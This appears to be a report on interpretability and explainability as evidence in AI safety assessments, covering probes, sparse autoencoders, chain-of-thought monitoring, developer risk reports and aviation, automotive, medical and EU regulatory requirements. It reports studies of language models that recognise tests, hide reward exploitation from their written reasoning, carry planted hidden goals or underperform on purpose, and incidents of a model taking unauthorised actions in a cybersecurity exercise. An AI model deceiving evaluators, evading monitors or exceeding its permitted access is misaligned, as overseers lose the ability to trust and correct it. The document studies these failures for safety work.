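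Several TÜVs, the German companies that inspect and certify technical equipment, assessed the safety concept. It received more outside scrutiny than the ventilator study or HUDD, but the TÜVs were also partners in the project, and they did not assess a train in service. Fraunhofer IKS gives no figures for how often the system misses an obstacle or stops when there is none.

Realistic tests are also scarce in related research. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical tools for monitoring, auditing and documenting AI systems. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic use or over a long period. The review also found that the tools rarely linked what a monitor detected in operation to the records of how developers had built the model. With such a link for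 the ventilator model, if a patient needed the tube again, the hospital could trace the bad advice to a version of the network and to the evidence that had supported its approval.

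## Interpretability evidence in safety assessments of large language models

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Unlike the gearbox model, they can sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it than they would in real use. The disguised models that fooled LIME and SHAP were deliberately built to do something similar, but the concern with language models is that ordinary training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

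Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, might help assess the safety of large language models. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test could differ internally from one that would behave well anyway. Developers hope to use such differences to find unintended goals before release and to explain misbehaviour afterwards.

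### Why developers write risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a policy that ties its safety commitments to the models' capabilities. Above a certain capability threshold, the company must prepare an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer did not intend, and explains how the company has reduced those risks to an acceptable level. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice version of such a case, written before any model had reached the threshold. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

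They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were not arguing that the risk was below a level fixed in advance, as "safety case" might imply. A railway engineer would find this strange. Without a safety target, a reviewer can dispute the risk estimate, but there is no set level of risk above which the model fails.

Conventional safety cases also assume that engineers specified what the system can do. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers discover a language model's capabilities only after training it. Their template for AI safety cases has seven families of evidence, one of which is "mechanistic". But they write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, so developers may often have little evidence of this kind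 to include.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two safety arguments a developer could make about misuse. The first is that the model isn't capable of the harm. The second is that skilled people tried to defeat its safeguards and found this hard enough. These arguments need interpretability only if the model might be hiding what it can do. To address misalignment, Shah and colleagues rely mainly on better training and on monitoring, and they say interpretability could improve both.

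Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on developers' own benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to game them.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning

Inside a language model, every word or word fragment becomes a long list of numbers called activations, which each layer of the network updates. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations from one layer. If *x* is the list of activations, a linear probe calculates

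$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers build a probe for harmful requests by running labelled examples through the model and fitting the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Running the probe takes very little computation, since the model has already calculated *x*. A high score shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that this information affects what the model writes.

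A probe needs somebody to choose the concept and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features *f*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

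The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are above zero for any one piece of text.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and that (3, 0) stood for French, (0, 3) for legal language and (2, 2) for an insult. Neither number would have a clear meaning on its own, because each contributes to two concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with three features could give each concept its own feature. Somebody would still have to work out what each feature stood for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most.

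Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps for much the same purpose as they use mechanistic interpretability, although this is not mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense because it requires no access to the activations.

Newer methods are still changing quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. The lens relies on an average of many slopes calculated at different positions in text, and some of those slopes are very noisy. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

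### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

SAEs attracted much research before anyone had shown that they were better than simpler tools at practical tasks. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were better at detecting requests for harmful help. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusal to help. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

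They expected SAE features to do well on the new prompts, because a classifier that used only one or a few meaningful features should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. The table gives its AUC, the ranking measure that Jia and colleagues used for the ventilator models, and the loss in performance when the probe used activations rebuilt by the original SAEs.

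| Prompts | AUC of linear probe | Loss with rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1.0 | 0.0009 |
| Held-out prompts of the same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 |
| New sources and new jailbreaks | 0.999 | 0.048 |

The SAEs lost information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more on unfamiliar ones, where a safety monitor is most needed. Classifiers based on a single SAE feature did worse than the linear probe. Those using five or more features nearly matched it, though a small gap usually remained on unfamiliar prompts.

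The SAE features did help find a shortcut in the data, like the hospital markers on chest X-rays. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this shortcut from the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. However, they cite other researchers who found such shortcuts with simpler methods.

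The linear probe's AUC is impressive, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ten million harmless daily requests would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argued that the result is not really evidence against SAEs, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into readable concepts might not produce a better classifier. Marks also thinks interpretability will be most valuable where nobody can label the right examples. For example, a model might have learned to tell people either what it calculates to be true or what they already believe. When people's beliefs are correct, both produce the same answer, so a probe trained on those answers can't separate them. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting examples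 as into interpretability.

That seems the more important disagreement for safety assurance. The DeepMind experiment had thousands of labelled prompts, while a developer looking for an unknown goal has none.

There is also direct evidence that SAEs miss many features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. A developer who judged these SAEs by how well they rebuilt the activations would have badly overestimated how many features the SAEs had found. However, real models may have a different structure from the artificial data.

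Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features, which might have let them show that the model contained nothing dangerous. An incomplete list can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change during 2026.

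### A search for a planted goal

The best-known test of whether interpretability can find an unknown goal is a contest that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Shah and colleagues note that the fourth team, which failed, was the only one without access to the training data.

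This is encouraging because, unlike the engineers in many tests of saliency maps, the teams did not know what to look for. But the training data may have helped more than the SAEs did. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good alternative for this task, and saw this as evidence that interpretability beats simpler methods less often than people had thought. Outside assessors, however, can search the training data only if the developer gives it to them.

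The contest involved one faulty model and no sound one, so it provides no false-alarm rate, and three successes out of four say little about the detection rate. Both numbers affect how much reassurance a clean result should give. Let *p* be the probability of misalignment before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is

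$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of misalignment, *p*, and the audit's false-alarm rate, *a*, are both 10%. A clean audit then lowers the probability of misalignment to 1.2% if the detection rate, *d*, is 90%, but only to 5.8% if *d* is 50%. No developer has measured *d* for goals that arise on their own in training, and goals that researchers planted may be easier to find.

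### What written reasoning leaves out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5's written reasoning as evidence when it assessed the model's safety before OpenAI released it in 2025. A model that deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities would seem safer than it was, so METR used an AI system to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped to show that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", because the reasoning alone could have been misleading.

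Anthropic's own experiments give good reason for that caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In another test, models learned to exploit hints that earned them points for wrong answers. They exploited the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most versions of the test their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

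A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to carry out a long and complicated plan without notes. These experiments may therefore understate how often a monitor would notice a serious attempt at sabotage. But this argument depends on models needing the notes, and they seem to need them less and less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

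Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as safety evidence. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds something bad in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave the bad part out. In a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz notes that the company's training had exposed written reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

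Lindsey argues that developers therefore need monitors that inspect activations directly. The argument is a good reason to work on such monitors, but it comes from the team that builds them and is not evidence that they work well enough yet.

### Interpretability in system cards and investigations

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains one of the most useful interpretability results in these documents. During tests for misaligned behaviour, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes this follow-up as an influential case.

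This is stronger evidence than a feature with a plausible name, because the researchers changed something inside the model and measured the effect, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of the horse pictures. The result also made the model look less safe than the ordinary tests had suggested. The method needs a control, since disturbing unrelated activations can also change a model's behaviour. It measures only the effect of the activations the researchers found, so the model could still have recognised tests in some other way.

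Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) used interpretability to judge behaviour that tests had already revealed. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. If so, better instructions about what is forbidden may not solve the problem. However, the activations may not justify the word "aware", because a feature that responds to descriptions of rule-breaking might become active whenever a risky command appears in the text, whether or not it influences what the model does next. The card based its overall verdict, that Mythos 5 was roughly as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, on behavioural tests.

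In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

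*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic found four earlier incidents of unauthorised access in records of what its models had done. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic found the fourth after staff noticed a set of overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR. A wider search then covered 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity.

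In these cases, researchers instead used interpretability to investigate behavior they had already found. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which researchers can study once they have a transcript. An accident investigator works similarly and can spend weeks on a single event. Searching millions of conversations for the same pattern would be much harder without knowing in advance what it looked like.

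### How much the risk reports depend on it

In their 2025 pilot report, Bowman and colleagues did not include interpretability among the main reasons for their conclusion. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not consider this sufficient by itself, so they also analysed the most likely routes to harm one by one. An internal team and METR both endorsed the estimated level of risk but questioned parts of the argument and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts as well as the public version.

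Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more formal structure. Its section on misalignment contains eight claims. The third, supported by four arguments, is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely".

| Basis of the argument | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on that basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
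| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Evidence from a model's internals belongs mainly in the last row, alongside many tests of behaviour, so it is only part of one of the four arguments for one of the eight claims. The four arguments support "very unlikely" only to the extent that they are independent. Anthropic probably judged its earlier models with many of the same methods as in the new assessment. If those methods can't detect some kind of misalignment, the first and last arguments both fail. Anthropic acknowledges related weaknesses, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

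Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as a best guess, but their reason had little to do with interpretability. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

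An assessor should take this criticism seriously, although the review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risk of models automating AI research. In May 2026, METR found that the February version did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had much better access for the August version, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed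 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers' agreement on the level of risk gives less assurance than it may seem to if they do not accept the argument for it. Conventional safety assessors approve a system because of the argument in its safety case, and an argument too weak to reveal a high risk would look much the same if the risk were high. METR did accept the argument from limited capability, but that argument will stop applying as models improve. Developers will then have to rely more on evidence about what their models are inclined to do, which will be harder to get from tests that models can recognise or from written reasoning that leaves more and more out. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so good behaviour in tested situations may not carry over to others.

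## What regulators and technical standards ask for

Aviation authorities and medical regulators can refuse to approve a product, whereas METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports but not stop a release. The regulators' demands therefore largely determine what evidence developers collect. A requirement for explanations shows what an authority wants, but it is not evidence that explanations achieve it. For each document, it helps to ask whether it requires an explanation, who needs the explanation and when, and how anyone decides whether it is good enough.

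### The position in 2021

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as industry saw it at the time. Its contributors included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. The paper says that an explanation can serve two purposes in certification, the formal process of showing that a system meets its requirements. It can give the authority confidence in the design, and it can help an operator control the system.

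They doubted that explanations could yet give an authority much confidence. A precise and correct explanation of a model would let the authority assess the design properly, but methods for showing that an explanation is correct were "still lacking". Much as Rudin had, they added that a nearly complete causal model of a neural network might as well replace the network.

The information an operator needs depends on who is in control. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has time to consider the model's reasons. A driver who suddenly has to take over from an autonomous car needs to know what is wrong and what to do about it. Delseny and colleagues warn that explaining the model's internal logic at that moment may be counterproductive. A fully autonomous system has no operator to inform, but after an accident, investigators have to find the cause and work out which other situations the same fault affects.

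### Aviation

The most detailed requirements come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance for companies seeking approval, sets 19 objectives for explainability (EXP-01 to EXP-19). It divides explainability in nearly the same way as the 2021 white paper. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, authorities and accident investigators. "Operational" explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

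Users' need for explanations depends on how much authority the AI has.

| Level | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Display that helps pilots spot other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit design |
| 1B | Assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A | Assistant that sets up the aircraft for landing | Enough for the user to cooperate with the system |
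| 2B | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
| 3A | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

EASA expects engineers and authorities to need explanations at every level, including 3B, with stricter demands for more critical systems. The applicant must list who needs explanations, describe what they need and document the methods chosen. The explanations should help strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. This last aim is the hardest, because an explanation that reveals one fault does not rule out others.

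EASA mentions saliency maps and local approximations only as examples of possible methods, and expects the list to change with research. It also treats confidence in the model's performance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" otherwise. This order is sensible because a clear explanation can't compensate for a model that performs badly.

Several of the 19 objectives concern monitoring and record-keeping more than explanation in the usual sense. The system should indicate a confidence level for an output and check that its inputs are within its design range. It should also store enough data, in onboard memory that survives a crash, for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. An assessor can test these functions fairly easily, for example by feeding the system an input outside its range.

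EASA wants explanations for users to be clear, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. It calls an explanation relevant if the user can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. Similarly, explanations were useful in the maze experiments because people could check the highlighted path themselves. An applicant could test relevance by measuring how many errors users catch with and without the explanation, but EASA doesn't ask for this in its guidance.

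EASA's guidance on when to give explanations also fits some of the evidence from pilots. EASA counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability". This training could answer the most common question in the flight simulator study, which was exactly what the system took into account. In time-critical situations, EASA sees no need for real-time explanations and no benefit from them.

EASA's advice on trust is less convincing. It suggests that the system might explain a decision afterwards to reinforce trust, and that users who already trust the system may accept less detail. But the more users trust the system, the more of its errors they may accept. EASA does recognise that an explanation warning of a malfunction should not increase trust.

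The weakest objective is EXP-17, under which the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA describes ways an applicant might comply with objectives EXP-11 to EXP-16 but describes none for EXP-17, although validity is the closest of the five qualities to fidelity.

Elsewhere in the same paper, EASA is more demanding about a different kind of surrogate model, one that replaces a slow physics simulation. Applicants must record the original simulation's accuracy, check the surrogate's accuracy against it, and deal with any uncertainty the substitution adds. The same checks would suit a surrogate that explains a neural network, because it raises similar questions.

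### The proposed aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn much of this thinking into detailed specifications. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it was the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, and the public had three months to comment. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

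120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone operators, describes individual articles of EASA's proposed rules. The rules would cover Levels 1 and 2 but exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. They would define an "extremely improbable" hazard as one expected less than once in a billion hours. The article on human-centred design would require operational explainability, which 120magl describes as the system's ability to give the operator the reason for a recommendation, but the proposal sets no numerical threshold for it.

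Pilots' organisations want AI systems to be explainable. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their decision-making. Taken literally, this would rule out most large neural networks, even those with post-hoc explanations. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) also lists transparent and explainable systems among the priorities for regulation.

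Much of the aviation framework is unfinished. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications with the existing rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. This issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The industry is also writing its own standard, ED-324, targeted for December 2026 according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

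In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It also warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. These principles are reasonable, but an assessor still has to decide what "fit" means for a particular system.

### Road vehicles

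On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures a manufacturer uses to control risk. The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation for countries, including the United States, that write such rules into their own law.

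GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties under the Global Technical Regulation. The manufacturer has to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation and on both tracks and real roads, document a safety case, and monitor and report on vehicles after they enter service. Explaining the driving model is not one of these duties, though a manufacturer could use explanations as evidence in the safety case.

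The lack of a pass threshold for explanations is part of a wider approach. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Much therefore depends on how well authorities can judge a safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation of this technology".

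The details are still under discussion. A UN working group will meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes safety-case provisions and end-to-end systems. End-to-end systems are harder to explain because they have few separate components whose outputs an assessor could check individually.

Two voluntary documents give manufacturers more help with the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI and argue that the system meets them. It treats explainability as one of several properties, including robustness, that may matter. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products and an independent assessment of it. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, but sets no pass-or-fail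 criteria for safety and prescribes no particular technology.

### General standards for safety and explainability

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, predates modern machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is an attempt to connect the two. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards can't, and there is no known way to make Class III technology acceptably safe.

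TR 5469 discusses transparency and explainability as factors that affect risk, which helps engineers decide how much other protection a system needs. But it is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to add requirements, guidance and worked examples in three separate parts. It was still in draft in 2025.

Explainability has had its own technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, since 5 September 2025. It describes methods that developers can use to meet different people's needs for explanations of machine-learning models, ways to evaluate those explanations, and their role in verification and validation (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its intended readers include regulators and auditors as well as developers.

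A shared vocabulary should make it easier to compare evidence from different developers, a difficulty that the literature reviews identified as one of the field's main problems. But TS 6254 describes options and sets no minimum standard for explanations, so an assessor can't fail a product for falling short of one. It is also meant for all kinds of AI, and a method that is good enough to explain a film recommendation may be far from adequate for a gearbox.

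### Medical devices

Medical regulators mostly ask for transparency, which is broader than explanation. In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device. This includes its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A developer can therefore be transparent about how well a model works even if the model has no readable logic.

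The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices similarly recommends that developers describe the model, the data behind it and its performance in different groups of patients, and give users the information they need to use the device safely. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final.

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from FDA regulation as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The rationale is that professionals who can see this explanation will not rely mainly on the software. The experiments on clinicians give little reason to assume this. However, the trial with the biased model involved medical images, and software that analyses images can't use the exemption.

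In 2024 the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, launched AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and the regulator work out what evidence a new kind of AI device should have. Explainability was one of the topics in its pilot. The lessons may influence later guidance, but the pilot sets no requirements for devices outside it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

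Article 14 identifies the risk of overreliance that the experiments measured, but it doesn't specify how many errors a human overseer must catch. A hospital could teach its staff about automation bias and give them explanations of the model's outputs, and they might still accept most of the model's mistakes.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, which is one of the few safety-critical uses covered. It leaves out critical infrastructure such as road traffic control and electricity supply. The list also generally excludes AI that is part of a car, an aircraft or a medical device, so somebody injured by a driverless car could not normally use Article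 86 to find out why the car failed to stop.

Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself* that European and British data protection law provides another right to an explanation of automated decisions with significant effects. Delseny and colleagues had already noted that the European law does not say how complete the explanation has to be, and they expected safety requirements to go further than the legal ones. Both rights mainly help a person understand or challenge a decision about them, whereas a safety assessor has to judge a system before it harms anyone.

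The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Those for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act applies mainly through sector-specific laws, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

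### The requirements side by side

| Document | Status | Is an explanation required? | For whom, and when | Measure or pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, March 2024 | Yes, except for users at Levels 1A and 3B | Engineers and authorities in development; investigators after accidents; users in operation | Five qualities, no threshold |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Yes | Operators, in use | A description of what the explanation is for |
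| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | Not among the main duties | Authorities may see one in the safety case | Few pass-or-fail criteria of any kind |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Only if the safety argument needs one | Developers and assessors, in development | Left to the developer's argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | No particular method | Independent assessors, over the whole life | No pass-or-fail criteria |
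| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | No | Safety engineers, in development | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published September 2025 | No, it describes methods | Everyone involved, over the whole life | Ways to evaluate, no general minimum |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | Recommends transparency | FDA reviewers before sale; users afterwards | Concerns the device's performance |
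| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | In force, duties in stages | Output must be interpretable | Deployers and human overseers, in use | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | In force, duties in stages | Yes, for listed uses | Affected people, after a decision | "Clear and meaningful" |

### What has changed since 2021

Delseny and colleagues ended their discussion with five open questions. One was how far certification needs explanations, and EASA has since made good progress on it. EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 systems in December 2021, and Issue 2 of that guidance now links the need for explanations to the AI's authority and how critical the system is.

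EASA's recording requirements give accident investigators the inputs and outputs they need before they can explain what happened. Investigators can then rerun the same version of the model and change one input at a time. The records don't show why the network responded as it did or identify other situations with the same fault.

Two of the questions were how to make sure that operators understand the information and how much of it they need in the time available. EASA now tells applicants to consider expertise, workload and urgency, but leaves applicants to work out most of the answers. It has not specified a test that would show whether an explanation works for real users under pressure.

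The requirements have barely changed on the remaining question of when an explanation is acceptable and how to measure confidence in it. Researchers have made more progress, with formal proofs for small image classifiers and tests on planted defects, but none of the documents in the table requires developers to use either. *Explainable AI* (2026) still says explainability "could open a new frontier" in certification. It proposes checking explanations against physical knowledge, such as conservation laws. That would give an assessor an independent standard for a turbine or a gearbox, but there is no comparable law for recognising a pedestrian.

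### Two readings of the missing threshold

Leaving out a threshold may be sensible because it gives regulators flexibility. A regulator that chose a popular fidelity score in 2024 might have picked a deletion test whose result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Developers would then have had a reason to raise the score without improving the explanation. EASA expects research to produce better practices that will let it add objectives later.

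Conventional certification also relies on judgement. No aviation rule sets a numerical minimum for code readability, but reviewers reject code they can't follow. Regulators can also limit the risk while methods are immature. EASA told Halldale that it was restricting how critical the first AI systems could be. In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, who runs training at a flight school, says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, which would leave years to develop better tests.

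On the other reading, the gap lets weak evidence pass. Suppose a company wants approval for the gearbox model. It states that inspectors need an explanation, chooses SHAP, and shows that inspectors find the scores clear and receive them in time. As evidence of validity, it cites the method's popularity and the opinion of a few engineers that the scores are plausible. The company has addressed every heading, although nobody has checked whether the scores are faithful to the model. An assessor who objects cannot cite a minimum requirement, and another assessor might accept the same evidence.

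The ventilator case study had the same weakness. Its researchers acknowledged that their evidence was not enough, but a company selling a product has less reason to do so.

The correct reading depends on how much of the safety argument rests on the explanation. EASA writes in its September paper that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A misleading explanation does limited harm if inspectors examine every gearbox thoroughly, whatever the model predicts. But if they examine only the gearboxes whose explanations look suspicious, the rate of dangerous failures depends directly on how many errors the explanations help them catch, so the missing threshold leaves the safety target incomplete.

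The case for flexibility is a good argument against imposing one fidelity score on every system, but it does much less to justify letting applicants avoid numbers altogether. A regulator could let each applicant choose its own measure and still require it to state, before the test, what result would count as a failure.

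## What a safety-oriented research agenda would need

Applicants can set a sensible pass mark for an explanation method only after somebody has measured what such methods achieve. Silva Neto and colleagues drew 11 areas for future research from the 271 papers in their review that discussed future work. One area is XAI, which has six themes: explanations structured for practitioners, models that are explainable by construction, uncertainty carried through the model's reasoning, approximate explanations of opaque models, systematic evaluation metrics, and assurance patterns. They hope this research will help systems meet their safety targets, but they don't say what result would settle any of the six themes.

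### Where the agendas agree

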